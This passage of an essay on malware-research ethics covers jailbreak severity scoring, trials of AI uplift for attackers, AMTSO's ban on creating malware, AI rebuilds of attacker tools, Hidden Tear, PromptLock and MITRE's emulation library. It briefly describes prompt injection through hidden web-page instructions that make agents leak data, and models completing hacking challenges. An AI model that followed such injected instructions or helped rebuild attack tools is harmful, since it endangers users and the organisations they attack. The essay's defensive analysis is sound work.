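Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that many online services used. The company assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious. If a jailbreak got a present-day model to produce the same output, the capability gain would be zero, and so would the overall score, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it.

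A zero on this scale means that the jailbreak adds nothing to the existing danger. The output can still be harmful, since Log4Shell still endangers anyone who never patched it.

By this reasoning, the Earth Alux report can deserve two scores for capability gain, depending on what its reader wants. Earth Alux also used a second backdoor that is popular with many other attackers, so a criminal who just wanted a backdoor could get one without the report. Anthropic also scores capability gain lower when an attacker needs expertise to tell good outputs from bad ones, and Trend Micro's unfinished code has a similar weakness. The report's capability gain for ordinary criminals in 2025 was therefore probably small. It was much larger for an attacker who wanted to pass as Earth Alux, because a generic backdoor would not serve that purpose.

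The analogy fails in several places, and discoverability fits worst. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak that is already public the highest score on this axis, because more attackers can use it. For someone deciding whether to publish a recipe, the opposite applies, because publishing does little harm if attackers can already find the recipe elsewhere. All public recipes also score about the same on discoverability.

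The breadth score depends on whether we assess the Earth Alux report or the method of giving threat reports to a model. The report would score low because it helps with only one group's tools. The method works, at least in principle, on every such report. Trend Micro made the method better known, though it had probably already occurred to many people.

Anthropic can also respond to a jailbreak by training its classifiers against it, and it lists the lack of a quick remedy as a reason to raise a jailbreak's score. Nobody can withdraw a recipe from the people who have saved it, so on a scale for recipes, the lack of a quick remedy would be normal, and assessors would need to reserve extra severity for something rarer.

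The biggest difference is that the scale counts only what attackers gain. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, which seldom help defenders, but threat reports exist to help defenders. A report could score high and still be worth publishing because it lets thousands of organisations find an intruder. The scale can help an author see how much a particular detail would help attackers, and someone then has to weigh that against the detail's value to defenders.

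Resilient Cyber raised two more objections that also apply to recipes. First, software companies spent years ranking flaws by a severity score that ignored whether anyone was exploiting them, and often fixed the wrong ones first. A recipe's score would have the same problem without evidence about whether attackers use such recipes. Second, AI companies that score jailbreaks of their own models have a conflict of interest, as would a security company scoring its own drafts. The article's author would prefer a scale run by an independent body, and discloses being a founding member of one such project.

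### What studies with people have measured

The most reassuring part of Trend Micro's result is the claim that an expert must still finish the work, but it is based on the researchers' experience with one model in 2025. Several groups have since tested how much AI helps people carry out attacks, though none tested recipes.

The most careful of these studies is a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, set 157 people three multi-stage practice attacks and gave half of them AI chatbots. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones, with or without AI. The gains were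 generally not statistically significant, so they could have been due to chance. But an 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, and a trial of this size, split between skill levels, could easily fail to confirm it.

AI helped novices mostly at the start, by giving them enough basic knowledge or motivation to get going, which Aguirre and colleagues called "onboarding." Novices who finished did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences weren't significant either. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, which slowed them down.

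*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, came closer to testing a recipe, because participants worked with code that models had written. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices got 0.88 steps further on average with the code than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A task-by-task analysis was less conclusive. It estimated that a random participant with the code would do better than a random participant without it 59% of the time, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no effect. The weaker participants gained most. Among people who completed tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers.

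Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports results that suggest the opposite, from a hacking competition with 1,078 teams. Of these, 120 used AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. Experienced teams became more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. Agents were not randomly assigned, so the teams that used them may have differed from the rest in other ways. Agents may also have required more of their users than chatbots did, at least at that stage.

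The results of these studies were soon out of date. The RAND team retried its own challenges with Claude Code, a coding agent, using models current in April 2026. Sperisen and colleagues found that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including those that nearly everyone in the trial had failed. The researchers deliberately gave it simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone able to install the program could now do the same.

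They did not repeat the trial with novices, so this last step is an inference, but it seems safe because a person who only has to type a request and restart a stuck program does not need much expertise. The more serious limitation is that nobody was watching the machines or trying to remove the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders.

Human skill still seems to matter in real attacks, as Biasini found in attackers' AI logs. But AI can also rescue a stalled attack, as it apparently did at an American retailer in September 2026. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), by the security company Symantec, describes intruders who had got into a web server but then kept making typing errors and ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day their commands became long and free of errors, apparently because an AI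 was writing them, and they were soon running commands on a second server. None of the techniques was new. Symantec judged from the pauses between commands that a person was probably passing results to the AI and pasting in its replies. The intruders may also have used AI earlier in the break-in, since similar scripts had appeared on three database servers in the same network several days before.

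Trend Micro's claim fairly described its own experiment but is out of date as a general statement about AI and hacking. Breaking into a vulnerable machine that nobody is defending no longer takes expertise. Finishing malware well enough to survive on a defended network may still take expertise, but none of these studies tested that with current models. McArdle expected this kind of change, telling Williams in 2025 that "the technology we're using today is the worst version we'll ever have".

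Researchers who publish threat reports should therefore stop relying on attackers needing an expert to rebuild the malware. A model that can rebuild it can often write malware without the report, which somewhat limits the risk that publishing adds. The risk of impersonation remains, because even a very capable model cannot imitate Earth Alux's private tools without information about them, and the report provides it.

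## The antivirus industry's rule against creating malware

Antivirus specialists were arguing about whether to create malware for research long before AI could write it. Many considered the practice forbidden, and in 2008 their testing body banned it in its principles. The drafters had to consider when a copy of existing malware counts as new malware, a question that regeneration with AI raises again.

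### The Consumer Reports test

In August 2006 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* announced that it had tested 12 antivirus products on 5,500 new virus variants "derived from six categories of known viruses", as Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) reported. The testers wanted to measure heuristics, the methods a product uses to recognise malware it has no signature for. They used new variants because no company could have written signatures for them.

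Hawes (2006), in *respecting testing*, wrote that a consultancy called Independent Security Evaluators (ISE) had provided the magazine with the variants, and that its president, Avi Rubin, had disassociated himself from the tests. Dunn (2006), in *Virus-creating magazine slammed*, mentions ISE only as helping with the design. It is also unclear whether every variant was a modified virus. Patrizio (2006), in *Vendors Cry Foul Over Anti-Spyware Tests*, wrote that all of them were, but an earlier news report, *AV Vendors Flip Over CU’s ‘Dummy Viruses’*, described only "the vast majority" that way.

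Little is publicly known about how the testers contained the variants. They ran them in a laboratory, and the antivirus researcher David Harley was willing to assume that they had taken the precautions they claimed. None of the critics reported that a variant had escaped. The magazine published no details of how ISE had made or checked the variants. According to Hawes, it suggested that giving them to industry experts afterwards would be a good idea.

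Much of the anger was about adding to the number of viruses. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Dunn that it was like testing fire stations by lighting fires around the country. The comparison is unfair because the magazine kept its viruses contained. The number was also small. Another antivirus company, Kaspersky, was adding about 200 signatures a day, so even if each of the 5,500 new viruses had needed its own signature, they would have taken about four weeks of normal work, although that work would have been on threats that no customer faced.

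Harley's open letter, *AV Testing SANS virus creation* (2006), raised a better objection, that nobody outside the test knew whether the variants worked. Earlier testers had used text files, broken viruses and programs that could not replicate. A product is right to ignore such files, and a test that counts this as a miss rewards products that raise false alarms. Harley noted that most of the generated files had gone unused but did not know whether this was significant. The testers might have discarded the files that did not work, which would be reassuring, but the magazine had not said so.

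Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing*, by the head of a security company whose products had done badly in the same review, argued that the testers could not fix this problem. Sending the variants to another laboratory for checking would mean distributing viruses, but without that check nobody could confirm the results. Antivirus companies routinely send each other real malware under controlled conditions, however, which weakens the argument.

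Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, defended the test, arguing that it was realistic because most virus writers modify existing viruses. Alan Paller of SANS, a security training organisation, wrote in an editor's note in its newsletter that the companies should thank the magazine for doing product research for them (SANS, 2006). The companies had reason to want this research. In tests by the laboratory AV-Comparatives, most products caught about 98% of known viruses, but the best caught only 58% of unknown ones.

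Critics replied that testers could measure this without creating malware. In a retrospective test, they stop updating a product, wait a month or two, and try it on real malware that has appeared since. Seltzer (2006), who had run such a test for a computer magazine, noted in *Ethics and Virus Testing* that a longer wait provides more samples but means the results apply to an older version of the product. That is a real drawback, though a result two months out of date is still useful to someone buying a year's subscription. Seltzer was more persuasive on safety, pointing out that test malware had no notorious history of escaping and that the same industry honoured people who wrote code to exploit software flaws.

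### A ban with exceptions

Hawes, who worked for Virus Bulletin, wrote that the antivirus industry believed creating viruses was never justified and would not employ anyone who had done so. Others on the same side were less absolute. Harley thought some researchers would never write a virus and probably none would write one unnecessarily, but left the decision to the individual.

The code of conduct of AVIEN, an association of antivirus users and specialists, made an exception to the rule. It allowed members to write replicating or destructive code if they were convinced that their own research or testing required it, but they had to work under strict controls and never publish the code (quoted in Aycock and Maurushat, *Future Threats*, 2007). AVIEN sounded stricter in public. When it objected to a university course on writing viruses, it called making new malware "completely unnecessary"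 (Help Net Security, *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*).

Researchers could face hostility even if they met AVIEN's conditions. Aycock and Maurushat describe a researcher who had made malware variants in a secure laboratory for a largely theoretical paper. Members of a conference audience attacked the researcher just for making them. Cryptographers, by contrast, had given a standing ovation to a colleague who broke several widely used methods. These are anecdotes, and the first is anonymous, but they are consistent with what happened to *Consumer Reports*.

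Security companies and testing laboratories formed the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, and it adopted its principles that October. The first is that testing must not endanger the public. *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), the amended version, also says under this heading that testers must not create new malware. It notes that one objection to new malware has been that there are already enough samples for everyone. It also accepts that testers may have legitimate reasons to change existing malware, so applying the ban requires telling a changed sample from a new one.

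AMTSO has little power to enforce any of this. Harley (2017) explained in *The (testing) world turned upside down* that AMTSO offers guidance and does not decide who may test. Harley also complained that malware creation was coming back into product comparisons. In 2000 a group of specialists had signed an open letter against testing with simulated viruses, but one signatory's organisation had since reportedly run a sponsored test with created or simulated malware.

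### What counts as creating malware

AMTSO's members tried to define "creation" at a meeting in Prague in October 2009. Virus Bulletin's *AMTSO members summit covers controversial issues* (2009) reported that the subject dominated the second day and that some of the debates were heated. The resulting paper, AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), dates from that meeting despite its later copyright date. It sets out the arguments on each side and mostly leaves readers to decide.

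| What the tester does | Why it may be creation | Why it may not be |
|---|---|---|
| Archives a sample, for instance in a ZIP file | Some archives add functions or start the program inside | The malware can do nothing new |
| Repacks it, compressing the program in a different way | Some packing tools add functions, such as resistance to analysis | The malware can do nothing new |
| Patches it, changing part of the file | Any change produces a new variant | The malware can do nothing new |
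| Generates a sample with a criminal's malware kit | The result is a new variant | The harmful part may already exist |
| Writes a new sample using existing techniques | "Undoubtedly" creation | No argument |
| Writes a new sample using new techniques | "Undoubtedly" creation, and a possible guide for malware authors | No argument |

In the disputed cases, one side defines malware by the file itself and the other by what the file can do. The second view makes more sense for most malware, because changing a few bytes of a password stealer does not make it steal anything more. It works less well for viruses that spread by copying their own file. If a tester patches one and it escapes, every later copy carries the change, and a new variant is in circulation.

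By these definitions, *Consumer Reports* may not have broken the rule that AMTSO later adopted. If ISE patched existing viruses, it is disputed whether that was creation, though the argument about self-copying files would count against ISE. Harley suspected that ISE had used virus generators, in which case the question is whether using a kit counts as creation. ISE clearly created malware only if it wrote some of the viruses itself.

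### Where an AI rebuild falls

Regeneration looks much more like what the rule forbids. In Check Point's rebuild of VoidLink, a model wrote new code from planning documents, and Trend Micro's model worked from a published report. Neither team altered an existing sample. It makes no difference that a model wrote the code, just as the critics in 2006 did not care that the magazine had used a consultancy.

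The argument for patching, that the result does nothing the original could not do, applies only to changing an existing sample, so a researcher could not use it to show that a rebuilt tool is not new malware. Both sides in AMTSO's paper agree that writing a new sample is creation, even if it uses only existing techniques and so adds no new ability to the world.

Intezer's rebuild of the Turla backdoor is harder to classify. Its agents started from the finished program. Turning a program back into source code is ordinary analysis, and a researcher who only reads the result has arguably created nothing. But compiling that code produces a new file, most of it newly written, which seems closer to creation than to patching.

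An incomplete rebuild may fall outside the ban. Code that cannot run is not malware by Harley's standard, so Trend Micro's unfinished fragments might not count. Check Point's code might not count either, since the company never said whether it worked. This standard is awkward because a researcher could comply by stopping just before the last repair, and a skilled attacker who got hold of the code could make that repair.

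AMTSO's ban also concerns testing, so strictly speaking it did not apply to Check Point's experiment, which was meant to find out how VoidLink had been made. But the explanation of the rule expresses "unanimous disapproval" of creating malware and of the risk to the public, and that risk does not depend on why someone wrote the code. AVIEN's code of conduct is a better guide because it also covers research. It would have required Check Point to be convinced that the rebuild was necessary, to control it strictly and to keep the code private. The company did not publish the code, but it has not described its controls.

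### Whether the arguments survive AI

AMTSO's paper discusses nine reasons for creating samples. Some are easy to dismiss. A tester who runs 1,000 samples through ten packing tools gets 10,000 files but learns little more than how products handle those tools. Creating samples because it is cheap and fast was also a weak reason, and it remains weak now that AI has made it cheaper and faster. Other reasons were stronger, and AI affects them in different ways.

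The main argument against creating malware was that real malware is plentiful. By 2009 researchers were finding more than 45,000 new samples a day, so the whole *Consumer Reports* collection equaled about three hours of new finds. AI probably strengthens this argument for ordinary malware. Arctic Wolf's samples show that testers can get unfamiliar AI-written files from real attackers without making any.

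The argument is much weaker for rare tools. Kovacs reported only 12 AI-linked samples in real use, and in a test of that size, one miss lowers a product's score by about eight percentage points. Once Check Point had published the fingerprints of its VoidLink samples, any company could block those exact files, so testing with them can't show whether a product would catch the next version.

The paper also argues against testers imitating attackers. If attackers are going to do something, testers can wait and collect the result, and if they aren't, doing it is not imitation. But the purpose of a test may be to find a weakness before attackers use it. Testers lose little by waiting when criminals release new variants every day, but they may never get a sample of a spying tool if its victims keep the files to themselves or never find them.

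Another objection was that artificial samples are unrealistic. In 2006 Igor Muttik of McAfee complained that *Consumer Reports* could not know whether its variants were the kind people would meet in real life, according to Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*. AI weakens this objection more than it weakens the others. If attackers get malware by asking a commercial model, a tester who asks the same model is imitating them fairly closely.

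A model's first attempt at malware still falls short of what an attacker would release. Harley pointed out that malware authors keep changing their work until the main antivirus products no longer detect it. If testers skip this step, their samples will be easier to detect than those real attackers use, and the products will look better than they are. But repeating it means developing malware that gets past the products people rely on. Such malware would be far more dangerous if it escaped, so it is harder to justify making.

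Harley's practical objection is that a tester cannot be sure a generated file is real malware. That is a good reason to check samples, but not to ban them. One way to check is to run them in isolation, as in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*.

The best argument for creating malware was that some defences can only be tested on malware that nobody has seen. Retrospective tests were supposed to make creating malware unnecessary, but AMTSO's paper notes that they work poorly on products that consult their makers' servers while running. Testers can stop updating the copy on their own machine, but they cannot stop the maker from updating its servers. Harley's 2017 paper describes how the big independent testers instead capture their own malware and use it in their comparisons. This works with connected products, though testers cannot be certain that a captured sample is new to every company.

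A newly created sample provides that certainty, but it is harder to contain when testing connected products. The testing machines need internet access, so malware that a product misses could reach other systems. Real samples carry this risk too, but an escaped copy of common malware adds little to what is already circulating, while a newly created one may add a danger that did not exist before. This is the strongest argument for the ban, and AI has not changed it much. AI has made generic malware so easy to produce that one more escaped sample would matter less, but a rebuilt copy of a private spying tool could still give attackers something they did not have.

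AMTSO's paper also considers testers who want to check a specific claim, such as that a product blocks every keylogger (a program that records what someone types). They could write a keylogger that uses a new technique and see whether the product stops it, but the paper warns that this might lead companies to spend money on an improbable threat. Rebuilding captured malware largely avoids that problem, because an attacker has already built the original. The case for an exception is therefore strongest when a tool is real and dangerous, too few working samples exist for a proper test, and imitating the tool's main actions would not be enough. That might justify some rebuilds of tools like VoidLink, but not repeating the *Consumer Reports* test with AI.

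### AMTSO's guidance since 2025

AMTSO does not appear to have changed the ban in response to AI. In September 2026 the 2009 paper was still in the archive under *Documents* on its website, and AMTSO's latest releases included no new rule on creating malware. One of those releases, an update to its framework for evaluating sandboxes (isolated systems for examining suspicious files), does concern AI. It covers sandboxes that examine language models as possible threats, which AMTSO (2026) calls "LLMs-as-samples", but does not address whether testers may use a model to write samples.

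The organisation has been more permissive about attacks on AI agents. In September 2026 it adopted guidelines for testing products that protect agents from attacks such as instructions hidden in a web page that trick an agent into sending out private data. The June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), came from a group that included staff of security companies and of testing laboratories such as AV-TEST. The draft allows testers to use attacks they created themselves, as long as they document each attack's origin and purpose.

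The draft's other conditions address many of the complaints from 2006. Testers should normally show that an attack succeeds when the security product is switched off, which addresses Harley's worry about duds. They should use invented data and servers they control, and keep detailed records. If a test reveals a new kind of attack, they should either follow responsible disclosure before publishing or remove the dangerous details. *Consumer Reports* would have faced less criticism if it had published evidence that it met similar conditions.

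They do not permit rebuilding malware, because the draft excludes ordinary malware testing unless it is part of testing a product's claim to protect agents. The draft doesn't explain why created attacks are acceptable in one field and not in the other. One likely reason is that attacks on agents are new, so testers have fewer real ones to collect, though this is also true of rare malware. Another may be that an instruction planted on a tester's own web page and aimed at invented data can do little harm elsewhere, while a working copy of a backdoor could be used unchanged on a stranger's computer.

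## Research malware that left the lab: Hidden Tear, PromptLock and MITRE's library

AVIEN allowed its members to write malware for research only if they never published it. Other researchers have released what they wrote, on purpose or by mistake. In 2015 a Turkish programmer, Utku Sen, published the code for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. Ten years later a team at New York University (NYU) uploaded an AI-driven prototype to a scanning site and set off a false alarm. MITRE publishes re-creations of attackers' tools so that defenders can test themselves against them.

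### Hidden Tear

Sen released Hidden Tear's source code in August 2015. According to SecurityWeek's *Educational Ransomware Abused by Cybercriminals* (2016), he described it as a "ransomware-like file crypter sample" and attached a legal warning. The warning, quoted in Security Affairs' *Hackers are blackmailing the creator of Open-Source Ransomware*, included the line "Do not use it as a ransomware!"

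Sen said he released Hidden Tear partly because beginners had nothing to learn from except diagrams and assembly code, the hard-to-read instructions that analysts extract from a finished program. In November 2015 he said the code was also a "honeypot for script kiddies", a trap for attackers who rely on other people's programs. *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* (2017) says Sen also hoped to ruin the people who sold ransomware by giving away a version whose damage victims could undo. He probably intended the trap from the start, since he had weakened the encryption before he published the code.

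The weak encryption was his main safeguard. Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs* explains that Hidden Tear also encrypted only files in a test folder on the desktop, and did nothing if the folder didn't exist. That protected a student who ran the program carelessly, but an attacker with the source code could change this restriction.

Criminals were using the code within months. The security company Bitdefender broke the encryption in all three versions of Linux.Encoder, an early piece of ransomware based on Hidden Tear. Another piece based on it, Cryptear.B, spread from a hacked Paraguayan website and demanded 2,000 Brazilian reals (about $500). It encrypted its own key along with the victim's files and never sent the attacker a copy, so paying was unlikely to help. SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware* reports that Sen found a way to recover the files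 through a weakness he had planted in Hidden Tear. He got the Cryptear.B sample from Yonathan Klijnsma, a researcher who had opposed Hidden Tear's release from the first day and had asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove it.

The planted weakness had thus worked at least twice. But Cryptear.B also showed that unskilled criminals make mistakes, a danger that weak encryption could not remove. Some later variants destroyed files instead of encrypting them, and no decryption tool could recover those files.

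Sen's second project, EDA2, failed more badly. Its encryption was sound, but he put a weakness in the control panel where criminals would store their victims' keys, so that he could break in and retrieve them. Criminals used EDA2 to make ransomware called Magic and ran the panel on a free web host. The host closed the account after abuse complaints, and the keys were gone before Sen could reach them. The closure, a step that normally protects people, removed the victims' best chance of free recovery. Sen said his main mistake was leaving the key database in the criminals' hands with no way for anyone else to get a copy, according to SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware*.

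Sen withdrew EDA2 because of this failure, but Magic's makers pressured him into withdrawing Hidden Tear. On January 26, Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* (2016) reported that they had offered to give victims their keys for free if he took Hidden Tear down. Sen refused at first, then said he would remove it in three days. At least one victim received a working key. The blackmailers called Magic an experiment and said they did not want money, and nobody has established why they wanted Hidden Tear removed.

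Sen's withdrawal of the code did little to stop its spread, because others had already copied it to new sites, as WatchGuard's *Ransomware* notes. A Securelist article reported 24 further samples in Kaspersky's collection. In 2016, *New Open Source Ransomware Based on Hidden Tear, EDA2* described three new strains that had appeared within two weeks and looked for web server and database files, which suggested that their makers were targeting businesses. A McAfee researcher said that nearly 30% of the new ransomware the company found in June 2017 derived from Hidden Tear. Trend Micro's *Ransom.Win32.HIDDENTEAR.B* describes a variant from a sample dated March 2024, eight years after Sen took the original down.

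McAfee's figure counts new ransomware, not victims, so it may exaggerate the harm, because amateurs could produce many weak variants that few people encountered. Some of those amateurs would have found other code if Sen had published nothing. The share is still large for one person's teaching example.

### Could the planted weaknesses have justified the release?

Sen's trap could have reduced the total harm if it had drawn criminals away from stronger ransomware. Let $d$ be the share of attacks using his code whose authors would otherwise have used unbreakable ransomware, and $r$ the share of victims who recover their files thanks to the planted weakness. Out of $N$ attacks, $dN$ victims would have lost their files anyway, and $(1-r)N$ lose them after the release. Leaving aside victims who pay, the release helps only if

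$$d + r > 1$$

Both numbers were probably low. *Backdoored Ransomware for Educational Purposes* (2016), a blog post by the malware researcher MalwareTech, called it unrealistic to expect even half the victims to recover their files for free, even if Sen obtained every key. Most would not know which ransomware they had or whom to ask for help. If half did recover their files, more than half of the attacks would have had to come from criminals who had given up stronger ransomware for the project to do more good than harm. MalwareTech thought hardly any criminals were switching and that the code mostly attracted newcomers who could not have written it. Sen later claimed some success in hurting ransomware sellers during 2016, but admitted that the project had failed.

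Sen's safeguard also depended on secrecy. Klijnsma pointed out that once Sen had explained how he weakened the encryption, criminals could repair it. Few seem to have bothered at first, and Kaspersky's *Variants Spawn from Hidden Tear Ransomware* (2016) says that the makers of the early spin-offs left the original errors in place. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* describes a later variant with a stronger combination of encryption methods. A planted weakness therefore hinders only attackers who don't bother to repair it, and the code remains usable after someone does.

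The educational case was not strong either. MalwareTech explained ransomware to non-programmers in one paragraph and argued that anyone who understood file encryption already understood the rest. That argument goes slightly too far, because students of any kind of software learn things from working code that they miss in a description. But they did not need a complete product with a ransom note. In BetaNews' *Sharing ransomware code for educational purposes is asking for trouble*, Martin Roesler of Trend Micro objected even to sample code, which he thought was unnecessary for sharing knowledge of how malware works.

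Researchers sometimes defend such releases by arguing that a public demonstration forces companies to fix a problem. G DATA (2016), a German antivirus company, accepted that this can happen and that publishing an efficient technique will increase its use. It did not think the argument worked for ransomware, because everyone already knew about the problem. That seems right, since companies knew about ransomware in 2015 and Hidden Tear did not reveal a specific flaw that anyone could fix.

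MalwareTech's own practice was more cautious. The author limited each published example to the one point it was meant to demonstrate, and tried to make it more trouble to weaponize than it was worth. Attackers had still managed it once or twice. The practice depends on weaponizing the code being laborious, and AI coding tools have since made it less so.

### PromptLock

The NYU team called its prototype Ransomware 3.0 and did not intend it for criminal use. The prototype used an open-weight language model to write the code for each stage of an attack while the program was running. The team began work in late July 2025 and finished its evaluation by the end of August, according to Washington Square News (2025), the university's student newspaper.

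During final testing, the researchers uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* says they did so "without clearly marking its academic origins". Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak company ESET checked new uploads there daily. He found the files on August 25, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, or on the morning of August 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025). ESET named the program PromptLock and announced it on August 26 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The company knew nothing about the files' origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded them.

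ESET was more careful than some later accounts suggest. Its August 27 press release already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and Cherepanov told CyberScoop that the company had seen no attackers using it. One clue was that the ransom's Bitcoin address appeared to belong to the currency's anonymous inventor. In an interview with ESET, Cherepanov said the program "does not pose a serious threat". But CyberScoop's first article said ESET claimed to have discovered it "in the wild" (in real use), and iTnews later wrote that ESET had believed malicious actors made the files.

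*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) is dated August 28. That fits the account NYU's engineering school gives in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, which is that ESET learned PromptLock came from NYU two days after announcing it. In a public correction dated September 3, ESET (2025) reported that the study's authors had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. It said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and it stood by its claim to have found the first known AI-powered ransomware.

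ESET might have avoided the confusion by waiting. According to Bloomberg Law, it announced the discovery the same day Cherepanov made it, although it had seen no attacks that would have made a delay of a day or two harmful. But it had no obvious person to ask, and a company that delayed warning people about a real threat would have deserved more blame. The researchers could have prevented the confusion much more easily.

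### What the paper said about containment

Raz and colleagues reported that they ran every experiment in a controlled, isolated environment and followed strict institutional guidelines. In their disclosure statement, they wrote that the "generated artifacts were never deployed beyond controlled test environments" and that "no usable ransomware samples were released". Neither that statement nor their ethics statement mentions VirusTotal.

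Both quoted claims may be literally true. The "generated artifacts" could mean the code that the model wrote, whereas the team uploaded the program that prompted the model to write it. NYU also maintains, in *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, that the program will not work outside the laboratory, which was a better safeguard than Sen's warning. But most readers would take the statement to mean that nothing had left the university, and by August 28 ESET had already published fingerprints of files that had left it.

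The upload also showed that a test file can reveal material researchers have chosen not to publish. In *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Raz told CyberScoop that the team was withholding many materials, including its prompts, for fear that attackers would use them. By then, ESET had already extracted prompts from the uploaded program.

Uploading a file to a shared scanner is therefore a form of release, even if the researcher only wants to know which products detect it. The NYU team could have installed antivirus products on its own isolated machines, but AMTSO's members found that this is a poor way to test products that connect to their makers' servers. If a team decides it needs the shared scanner, it should say so in the paper and assume that strangers will analyze the file.

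Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got defenders talking about a new kind of threat. The security company Splunk did use the sample to write six detection rules, described in *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, but a labelled sample would have worked equally well. The mistake added publicity, since Raz himself said that presenting the program as "in the wild" had made the coverage widespread. Researchers should not count that as a benefit, because part of the attention came from a false belief.

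ESET correctly judged that the program was unfinished or experimental. It did not know who had written it, and no amount of technical skill could have revealed that from an unlabelled file. The episode therefore falls well short of showing that such systems are "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts", as Raz also told iTnews. Criminal use is better evidence that the threat was real. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* recounts Anthropic's report, from the same month, that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

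### What a label can do

The NYU team could have labeled the program in a few minutes by putting the name of the university, the project and a contact address inside it, where an analyst who extracted the prompts would have seen them. The team could also have sent the file's fingerprint to the main antivirus companies before the upload or on the same day. Cherepanov would then have known whom to contact, and ESET could have announced the program by name as a research prototype, so the public record would not have been wrong for eight days.

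Researchers might worry that a label would spoil the test, because a product could react to the words "research malware" instead of the program's behaviour. They could leave the label out of the tested copy and notify the companies using only the file's fingerprint, or tell them as soon as the scan had finished, and either would have been enough here.

A label doesn't prevent misuse, since anyone who obtains the file can delete the label and use the rest. Nor does it prove by itself where the file came from, because a criminal can write a university's name into a program. Antivirus products should keep blocking labelled samples, and analysts should treat the label as a reason to contact the people it names. Those people need a record of what they made and when, so that they can confirm whether a particular file is theirs. A shared mailbox is a better contact than a student's address because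 samples outlast doctoral projects.

Labels matter more for a rebuilt tool than they did for PromptLock. ESET had nothing to compare PromptLock with, so it treated the malware as new and its author as unknown. An unmarked copy of VoidLink or of the Turla backdoor would have led analysts to blame a known attacker, and the closer the copy, the harder that mistake would have been to detect. The NYU researchers did not expect to be mistaken for criminals, so a team that regenerates a group's tool should label every version as a copy, starting with the first, even if it never intends the file to leave the lab.

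### MITRE's library

MITRE's adversary emulation library contains plans for imitating known attacker groups and, for many of those groups, software that re-creates their tools. Its stated purpose is to let organisations test their defences against the behaviour of real attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with member companies, publishes the library on GitHub under a standard open-source licence. Anyone can download and change it without identifying themselves. The plans carry a notice that people should use them only for security assessment or research, with prior authorisation.

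This notice is no better a barrier than Sen's, because a criminal can ignore both and MITRE does not check who downloads the library. If the library is more defensible than Hidden Tear, the reasons must be what it contains and who can use it.

The most important difference is that MITRE copies attacks that have already happened, so the attackers already have the original tools. With sources like those in the Blind Eagle plan, a defender can see which real behaviour each part of a test represents. Sen also imitated a known kind of crime, but he gave people without the skill to write ransomware something close to a finished product. Anyone following one of MITRE's plans has to set up several machines and understand what each step is for, which is reasonable to ask of a security team and discourages most script kiddies.

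The origin of MITRE's code is also much easier to trace. The collection carries MITRE's name and has a fixed public address, so an analyst who finds a suspicious file can compare it with the published version. Some plans include rules for recognising the re-created tools, and companies whose commercial security products MITRE tests see the tools' behaviour directly. These measures don't stop someone who rewrites the code, but they make a misidentification like PromptLock's unlikely.

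The software also saves defenders the specialist work of turning reports into a working imitation, and a shared library lets them compare results. Hidden Tear gave defenders very little benefit of this sort, because real ransomware was plentiful and the released version was weaker than the ransomware they faced.

No widely reported attack has used MITRE's re-creations. After several years of open publication, that is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. If an attacker changed the code enough, investigators might not recognise it, and if they did recognise the behaviour, they might blame the group that MITRE had imitated. Criminals have also had easier choices, such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, which do much of the work for them.

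AI could remove some of that protection. A model can follow one of MITRE's plans and supply the expertise that a reader used to need. AI also makes the library somewhat less necessary, because defenders can use systems like the one Choi and colleagues built to make rough imitations of their own. MITRE therefore has less reason than it had in 2020 to release complete software for every group. For a tool that few attackers have, it could publish the plan and the detection rules but leave out the parts that are hardest to write, much as some researchers redact their exploit code.

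That would also be a sensible default for a team that has rebuilt a captured tool. Defenders gain most from a release when many organisations face the tool and cannot test their defences without running something like it. VoidLink does not obviously meet that condition, since defenders already had ways to detect it. A release would also have put an advanced framework within reach of people who had only read about it. For the VoidLink rebuild, it would be better to keep the code in the laboratory, mark it as Check Point's, and publish a contact address for other defenders with questions.

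## The dispute over publishing exploit code

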